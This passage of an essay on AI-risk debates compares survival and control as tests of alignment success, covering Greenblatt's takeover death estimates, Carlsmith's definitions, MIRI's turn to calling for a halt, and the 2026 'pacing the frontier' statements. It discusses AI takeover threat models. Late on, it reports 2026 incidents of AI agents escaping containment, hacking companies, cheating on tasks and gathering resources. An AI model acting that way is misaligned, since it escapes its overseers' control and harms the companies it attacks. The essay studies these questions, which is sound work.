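- They actively want people dead, or want to alter them in some way that amounts to killing them. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, although training gives AIs a lot of contact with humans and might leave them with odd preferences about people.

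A little concern for people would easily block only the second route. Greenblatt thought keeping people physically alive would delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. Keeping them as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI that cared very little might therefore move people into a shelter and destroy everything outside it. But an AI in danger of losing a war would not take a serious risk for something it hardly cared about.

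He put the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, whether because they cared or because somebody else would compensate them. He then allowed a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to wait a month. They might be competing so fiercely that whoever stopped to protect humans would fall behind. Or they might simply never get round to it, as people and organisations seldom do a good job on their tiniest priorities. This gives:

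0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

In about 70% of takeovers, then, a small motive exists and is enough. He raised the chance of survival slightly because some AIs might care a good deal more, and because some might not want to expand quickly. He ended with these estimates:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
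| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle for power | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | about 25% of people in expectation, on the same condition |

If the three chances are independent, the total chance of extinction is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. Greenblatt gave it as roughly 25%. He expected about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of takeovers, so the expected share of deaths is:

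0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.5

With a world population of 8 billion, that is about 4 billion deaths.

Greenblatt described his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post, he had put the chance of a takeover killing more than 99% of people at 50%, with a two-thirds chance that those deaths included everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later edited the comment to lower the 50% to perhaps 20%. His figures are useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but there is no good reason to prefer 25% to 15% or 40%.

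Greenblatt's most important assumption is the 85% chance that the AIs would care at least a little about people. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put that chance at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that an AI would have real concern for people only if alignment went very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover. If alignment went only partly well, the AI might fill the world with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day. With 15% in place of 85%, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough to keep people alive falls from about 70% to 12%, which brings Greenblatt's conclusion much closer to Yudkowsky's.

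If Greenblatt is right, three-quarters of AI takeovers leave survivors, and so pass Yudkowsky's test. Most would probably come close to his stricter limit, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, without clearly meeting it. Let q be the chance that a takeover kills more than an eighth of the world's 8 billion people. The expected share of deaths can't be higher than it would be if everyone died in those cases and exactly an eighth died in all the others:

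0.5 ≤ q + (1 − q)/8, so q ≥ 3/7 ≈ 43%

The true figure could be anywhere above 43%, so Greenblatt's estimates do not settle whether a typical takeover would meet the limit.

### Judging by control

Greenblatt did not think these differences should change what people do, because even a takeover without extinction would leave humans powerless and probably make the future much worse. Christiano likewise considered the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and said he cared a lot about an "excellent and flourishing civilization, not just whether we literally die".

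The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes control in his definition of success. In his account, people have solved the alignment problem once they have avoided a bad takeover, built superintelligent AI agents, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. A bad takeover is one flagrantly against the intentions and interests of the AI's designers or users.

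Carlsmith does not require AIs to share human values. He is satisfied if people can keep a superintelligence under control and get it to do useful work, even if it would rather be doing something else. He thinks many people have absorbed from Bostrom and Yudkowsky the idea that an aligned AI must be fit to receive unlimited power, which he considers needlessly ambitious. He also rejects the minimal version of the problem, in which an AI completes a task involving a strawberry with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone, because he wants to know what a fuller solution would take.

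Carlsmith had separate terms for lesser successes. A civilisation that never builds dangerous superintelligent agents has avoided the problem, at least for as long as nobody else builds them. One that builds them, prevents a takeover and gets little use out of them has handled the problem with a major loss of benefits. Yudkowsky ruled out useless systems by requiring a pivotal act, because he expected somebody else to destroy the world soon afterwards. Carlsmith's requirement of benefits would apply even without reckless competitors, because a harmless AI that did nothing would save everyone from AI but leave diseases uncured.

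Christiano's warnings also centre on takeover. On joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

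By November, Christiano was more worried. Field reported that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after, but said that even if nobody did, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

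An OpenAI board member described the risk over three years as something like a coin flip if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped governments would slow it down. A week later, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he said the chance of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers took no precautions. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not the board.

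Christiano did not leave death out of his lectures. He told the audience that for most of them an "AI accident" was the likeliest cause of death, a remark that Gibbs (2026) put at the head of *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. But takeover was the event whose probability he estimated. A reader of the 2023 discussion, surprised that so many people there did not expect extinction, asked whether "P(doom)" meant the chance of unaligned AGI, of everyone dying, or just of a bad outcome. The answer makes a large difference to the numbers. Take Christiano's September estimate of 15% over three years, and suppose for illustration that his 2023 figure and Greenblatt's 2025 figure both apply to it:

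- A takeover has a 15% chance.
- A takeover with billions of deaths has about a 7.5% chance.
- A takeover that ends in extinction has a chance of just under 4%.

Someone judging only by survival would see about a quarter of the danger that Christiano sees.

### Which takeovers would pass a survival test?

The two tests give different answers for several of the futures that these authors have discussed:

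| Outcome | Any survivors? | Do humans keep control? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves people on Earth or in a shelter and takes everything else | Yes | No |
| The AI kills billions while taking over and spares the rest | Yes | No |
| The AI keeps everyone safe and comfortable but overrules them | Yes | No |
| A sovereign carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) | Yes | No, after the launch |
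| The AI replaces people with copies it prefers | No, as Soares counts them | No |
| An attempted takeover kills billions and fails | Yes | Yes |

In the first three futures, people survive but lose control. These futures involve very different amounts of suffering, but neither the survival test nor the control test distinguishes between them. Humans might also keep control through a disaster that killed most of them, as in the last future.

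The sovereign is an awkward case for anyone who judges outcomes only by whether humans keep control. It would act for humanity's sake, but nobody could stop it, so it seems to meet Christiano's definition of a takeover. Carlsmith treats it as a possible benign takeover and regards deliberately handing over power this way as a last resort. MIRI's researchers were more willing to accept it as a long-term aim if the machine's goals were right. Yudkowsky's 2004 version would also shut itself down if humanity would rather have no such machine.

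Soares has been the clearest about futures in which an unfriendly AI leaves people a little room. In his reply to Christiano, he said he could not confidently rule out humanity getting "a small future" on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo, or perhaps even around a star. He hadn't tried hard to work out which outcome was likelier, because it mattered little compared with securing "the cosmic endowment in the name of Fun", meaning the reachable universe and a good life for those who would fill it. He would therefore count such a future as an almost total loss, even with survivors. This agrees with his 2022 statement that safety was only a proxy for a much larger goal.

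One commenter thought this made it especially important for MIRI to be right about extinction. The commenter argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If MIRI cared mainly about the galaxies but won support by telling people they were almost certain to die, it would need very good evidence that they were. The commenter compared MIRI to climate activists who falsely say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

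Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He knew of no plausible future for humanity after such a takeover that did not involve what he would plainly call death. He thought it unlikely that people would survive but be confined to the solar system and held forever to a low level of technology. He agreed that if he expected that outcome, he should not say humanity would die. He also doubted that most people would, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their families. He has kept to his prediction. When the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he said yes, if people build it with anything like modern methods and their present understanding.

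Yudkowsky's position is harder to establish. If his 2022 sentence is read literally, all three takeovers that leave survivors are successes, and work that makes a takeover kinder counts as progress even if it doesn't make one less likely. If researchers who expected a takeover raised the chance that it would leave survivors from 10% to 75%, they would multiply the odds of survival by 27 and earn almost five bits of dignity, even though humanity would still lose control in every case.

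He almost certainly did not mean this. In 2004 he judged that humankind loses its future in *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect everyone and overrule them, though he ranked a humane external ruler above death. By 2022 he expected no survivors unless somebody had managed to align the AI, so he would have taken survivors as evidence of alignment. His 2024 argument about sunlight likewise holds that an AI would spare the Earth only if it cared about people, and he thought nobody knew how to build such an AI. If Christiano is right that an AI might spare people through an accident of its training or because somebody else might reward it, survivors would not be evidence that anyone had solved alignment.

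## 2023 to 2026: MIRI asks for a halt

Until 2022, Yudkowsky and MIRI put forward plans that ended with somebody building a powerful AI, and they judged success by what that AI did. In 2023 they began asking governments to stop everyone from building one. Under the new standard, success means that nobody builds a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

### Why Yudkowsky had ruled out a halt

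In point 4 of his June 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so groups with less and less computing power become able to build a dangerous system. If all the leading companies and governments held back, he argued, they would only delay the disaster. To prevent it, they would have to stop progress in computer hardware and software worldwide.

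Suppose that every year better algorithms halve the computation needed to build a lethal AI, and that governments forbid anyone to use more than a thousandth of the amount needed today. Ten halvings reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,024, so after ten years a project could build the lethal AI without breaking the limit. A lasting ban therefore has to keep lowering the limit or end the research that improves the algorithms.

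Bensinger had also doubted that anyone could enforce a lasting ban, and in 2021 Yudkowsky had said that governments would have to be willing to start nuclear wars over one.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky nevertheless asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a *TIME* article. He wanted a ceiling on computing power that would come down as algorithms improved, which addresses the problem in point 4. He also accepted the consequence he had named in 2021, writing that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. He had not found an easy way to enforce a halt, but he now thought people should try.

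### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI made an international halt its first objective in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published in January 2024. It wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge of the subject and its "justified confidence" in its own understanding had changed drastically, and until people could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users.

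Until recently, MIRI had put more hope in a solution that used aligned AI than in a treaty, because the obstacles to a treaty seemed obvious. It gave two reasons for changing its mind.

One reason MIRI called for a halt was that it had lost hope in technical work. In December 2020 Soares had written that the research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and by 2023 MIRI still had no plan it believed in. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more capable than some of its staff had expected, which suggested that less time remained. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

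The other reason was that the public had reacted better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

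Even so, MIRI thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us". It chose this work because every other plan it knew of looked worse. The reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. Let h be the chance that campaigning produces a halt that holds, b the chance of survival if it does, and a the chance of survival otherwise:

P(survival) = h × b + (1 − h) × a

Suppose the chance of survival is 1% without a halt and 60% with one, and a campaign has a 5% chance of securing a halt. The campaign raises the overall chance of survival from 1% to about 4%, whereas research that doubled the chance of survival without a halt would raise it to 2%. In Yudkowsky's unit of dignity, the campaign is worth about two bits and the research one. But if the chance of survival without a halt is 50%, the same campaign adds only half a percentage point. MIRI's priorities therefore depend heavily on its pessimism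 about what happens without a halt.

MIRI no longer saw alignment research as its main hope. It still planned a range of research, some of it to support its policy work, but expected to put policy and communications first. It later stopped supporting its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the kind of theory that the 2014 agenda had prioritized.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that it should turn towards work regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

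A commenter questioned MIRI's pessimism, arguing that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and progress was quick once Einstein dropped that assumption. If alignment is like this, MIRI's failure is weak evidence that others will fail. But such a breakthrough can take decades, as it did in physics, and MIRI didn't think people had that long.

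MIRI also described a lesser goal in case governments lacked the political will for a moratorium. They could build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. A serious but survivable AI disaster might change their minds, and MIRI wanted the off switch to be in place by then.

### What does MIRI want the time for?

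MIRI did not want the halt to last forever. In the update, it repeated Soares's view that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. But it thought a halt could be hard to end, because regulators may struggle to tell when further progress has become safe.

To get round this, Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on emulating human brains in computers or raising human intelligence by other means. He thought this would be far less risky and that officials could recognise success much more easily. He and Yudkowsky both believed that humans at their present level of ability should not try to align a superintelligence, and should leave the task to more intelligent people or to successors of humans. Others at MIRI were more hopeful about alignment research by present-day humans.

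Several readers doubted that enhancement could come in time. One wrote that selecting embryos over several generations would work but take decades, and that editing genes for intelligence would not be possible soon because thousands of genes each have a tiny effect. Another replied that scientists already knew enough of the relevant gene variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though probably much less in an adult. Even if that is right, a child conceived in 2024 would turn eighteen around 2042 or 2043, about ten years after the median date in MIRI's poll, so enhancement by this route needs a halt first. A halt would also keep the most intelligent of these children from helping to build dangerous AI sooner.

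Brain emulation might be faster, but some of MIRI's readers thought it was a terrible idea. Whoever owns the computer has absolute power over an emulated person, and could make them experience many years of torture in a minute. Emulated people who can copy themselves and think faster could also overpower ordinary humans. Another reader argued that a brain emulation with enough improvements is a superintelligence, with a more tangled design than engineers would choose. The danger of torture matters especially when survival is the measure of success, because a world full of captive emulations would count as a success.

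### Do pivotal acts and CEV still have a role?

In 2021 Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act that people could carry out without an AGI. An enforced worldwide halt would be one, since it would prevent others from building a lethal AI while it lasted. In the 2025 argument about MIRI's history, the commenter Habryka called an international ban a pivotal act and said MIRI was still working on one. The commenter jessicata replied that MIRI had formerly thought it needed an aligned AGI to carry out a pivotal act. Both can be right, since MIRI still wanted what a pivotal act would achieve but now wanted governments, rather than an AI, to achieve it.

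The halt replaces the limited AI in MIRI's 2017 plan. The stable period and the eventual goal of a good long-run future remain, but enhanced people are now expected to do much of the work during the stable period.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) moves even further into the future. In the comments on the strategy update, someone answering for MIRI imagined that AI was easy to use for a concrete job like building nanotechnology but hard to use for CEV. The commenter would then prioritize using AI to prevent anyone else from destroying the world, and would not give up any of that plan's chances to make an agreement between governments more likely. Afterward, people might want to slow down to keep moral mistakes out of the early work on CEV. On this account, MIRI turned to treaties because it no longer expected anyone to succeed with the limited AI, and would have preferred the old plan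 if it had.

A halt also changes how safe the first superintelligence has to be. Yudkowsky's 50% limit of 2022 made sense only because he expected a competitor to kill everyone soon afterwards. If a halt worked, the risk of waiting might be a few per cent, so switching on an AI like Gamble, with its 40% chance of killing everyone, would be far worse than waiting. An AI as harmless and useless as a sponge would also no longer be a failure, because no competitor would be about to destroy the world.

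MIRI gave no number for how low the risk must be before a halt should end. But its conditions, drastically better knowledge and justified confidence in that knowledge, are much closer to the solid theoretical understanding it wanted in 2014 than to Yudkowsky's 50% threshold of 2022. He meant that low bar for an emergency, which a successful halt would end.

### Is the difficulty of alignment a good argument for a halt?

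Wei Dai had argued for a similar strategy in 2011 and several times since, but he thought MIRI was making the case for it badly. MIRI had once been overconfident that it could quickly build and align an AI, and Dai suspected it was now overconfident in the other direction. He didn't see how anyone could be so sure, so far in advance, of how hard alignment would be.

He put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeded at about 50% too. "Doom" for him included losing most of the future's potential value. His figures imply:

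P(good future) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Dai put the chance of a good future at 25%, rising only to 50% if somebody proved tomorrow that alignment was solved. He worried that humans have safety problems of their own, such as bad philosophy and a readiness to believe strange things from persuasive speakers, and that they would have to become much wiser before they could be trusted with godlike powers. He thought these odds more than justified a pause, even without certainty that alignment would fail.

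Dai also feared for MIRI's credibility. Alignment might make progress over the next few years, or seem to most people to be making it. If MIRI had rested its whole case on the claim that alignment was extremely hard, nobody would listen when it turned to other dangers. Other people who wanted a pause might lose credibility too.

One reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it proves wrong about alignment. The person answering for MIRI agreed, and pointed out that its public case did not rest only on alignment being very hard. Policymakers can check that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that many leading figures see a serious chance of failure. They would find it much harder to check that a solution is generations away.

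But the same person admitted that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that people won't solve alignment in time. They also refused to shift the emphasis towards people misusing superintelligence. A government that believes bad people could control such a system will probably believe that it could too, and will want to build one before its enemies do. This is a good reason not to make misuse the main message, but it does not answer Dai's worry about what even well-meaning people would do with an aligned superintelligence. MIRI's side considered that worry serious, but thought it should wait until humanity had avoided killing itself.

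### The book and the proposed treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky said that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist, but someone "just has to say what's actually happening".

The book's title leaves out an important condition. The book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The claim doesn't cover a superintelligence that people build after they have learned much more. In 2022 Yudkowsky had described the least that a first powerful AI would have to achieve. The book advises against building that AI under present conditions.

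A reader can accept this advice while doubting the claim. The reviewer in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but still thought that everyone would probably die, and that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions was therefore "highly unwise". The philosopher who put the risk at 10% could also call it unwise, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. This supports Dai's view that the case for a halt does not need near-certainty. Kraus (2025), who began his review with Yudkowsky's 2022 "death with dignity" post, went further in doubting the claim and titled the review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

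Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to take drastic action. In the online discussion *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro summarise the book to keep personal bias out of the summary. According to that summary, the book calls for an immediate worldwide halt, with computing power gathered in a few places under international supervision. Governments would outlaw research that makes AI more capable and, if necessary, disable rogue data centres.

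In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher drew on MIRI's research to present a more detailed version (Scher, 2025). He proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make a limit on computing power useless (see point 4). Scher compared it to past arms control agreements but acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. A nuclear inspector can look for enriched uranium, but the same chips can run a customer service chatbot or train a more powerful successor.

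MIRI's governance researchers also compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, considering the risks of loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. MIRI's quarterly update *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reported that a halt was the only one of the four without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. This comparison covers more than survival, because people can survive a permanent dictatorship. MIRI was again using a standard closer to Bostrom's existential catastrophe than to the slogan about survivors.

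Some people who favour a treaty have asked how it would end. MIRI's January 2024 conditions describe what humanity must know, but not who decides whether it knows enough. Governments might end the halt as soon as it becomes expensive if the standard is too vague, or keep it forever if the standard is too strict. MIRI would consider a permanent halt a tragedy. In a late 2025 statement, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Scientific consensus is easier to observe than justified confidence, but it can be wrong.

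### Does the 2022 standard apply to current AI?

By 2026 AI agents were causing, on a small scale, the kind of trouble MIRI had warned about. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien recounted how agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and started hacking other companies in July. Large groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and gain resources.

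Everyone's survival did not mean that anybody had solved alignment in Yudkowsky's sense. His 2022 standard applies to an AI powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act, and nobody had used these agents to stop the world's other AI projects. That July, Soares also distinguished models that "sometimes break out of our secure enclosures" from the future AIs he feared, which might hide their tracks, improve their own intelligence and build factories that doubled every few hours until they covered the continents. For him, as for Yudkowsky in 2022, surviving weaker systems does not prove that people will survive a much stronger one.

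The summer's incidents are still relevant to whether people are getting closer to meeting the standard. An agent that ignores its limits to do better on a task lacks the restraint that the strawberry problem was supposed to test. But people discovered the incidents and could respond, so these were the sort of early failures that Christiano hoped researchers would learn from.

### MIRI and the proposals to pace AI

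In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI. MIRI reported the statement in its update that month and urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. MIRI had also published an article in *The Hill* calling on the US government to lead the effort.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

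The open letter's request is much like the off switch that MIRI proposed in 2024 as the best goal short of a moratorium, so Soares had little against it, though he called "pace" a weasel word. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced his verdict on each clause. Soares was glad the signatories admitted that AI research might accelerate out of control and that society might need to buy time. He judged the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft.

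Soares objected most to the joint statement's description of the danger. The signatories began by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. As Soares saw it, experts were arguing over whether AI had a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

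Soares also saw no use in buying time for "security measures" and "oversight", because he did not think either would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. He thought the time had to be used to avoid building superintelligence, whereas the signatories' wording left room for building it with better safeguards.

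Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better, but thought many people would not have signed if it had included the word "stop". He argued that security and oversight were necessary even if they weren't enough, and that "pacing" let people support the preparations without agreeing that the time had come to use them. The number of signatures gives this argument some support. By one observer's count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, along with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Still, a government that reads only the mild version may build tools too weak for the halt that Soares thinks it will need.

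That autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. He promised that progress would still seem fast. In a second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

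Amodei's plan doesn't meet MIRI's standard because it lets companies continue towards superintelligence, though more slowly, and MIRI wants them to stop until people understand far more than they do now. Amodei would need to be convinced that people cannot build AI safely before he supported stopping, while MIRI would not let anyone proceed without justified confidence that they can. Someone unsure whether people can build AI safely would therefore continue under Amodei's rule but wait under MIRI's.

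Two critics outside MIRI made similar criticisms of the plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the slowdown would need an international agreement. Unlike MIRI, Lifland also had a fallback plan. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thought American companies should resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

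The mathematician Olle Häggström scorned Anthropic's first step as too small. For 14 days after training a model more capable than any before it, the company would not use that model for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, which would make the total delay 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thought that slowing to 85 was a fairer comparison, and that the driver should stop.

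### What if there is no halt?

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thought that many people worried about AI relied too heavily on a halt. He recalled that before about 2023 they had generally considered a global pause unlikely and had prepared for a race. He thought they were right to become more hopeful about a pause after ChatGPT, and he agreed that it offered the best chance of survival. But newer members of the movement seemed not to know there had ever been a backup plan.

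In that plan, the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the others. When they are close to superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their lead allows, perhaps two months or six, and use their most advanced AIs to work on alignment. Then they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before a less careful rival can release one. If all the careful companies stop now, or their most worried employees resign, nobody will be able to carry out the plan.

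Alexander was arguing against people who want companies to stop unilaterally even if the race continues without them. MIRI mainly demands that governments stop everyone, which would not give up the careful companies' lead in the same way. But his question about a backup is hard for MIRI, which said in 2024 that it had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time if policy failed to provide more time. If the race continues, the makers of the first superintelligence will have to decide how much risk to accept with a rival close behind, as in Yudkowsky's 2022 list.
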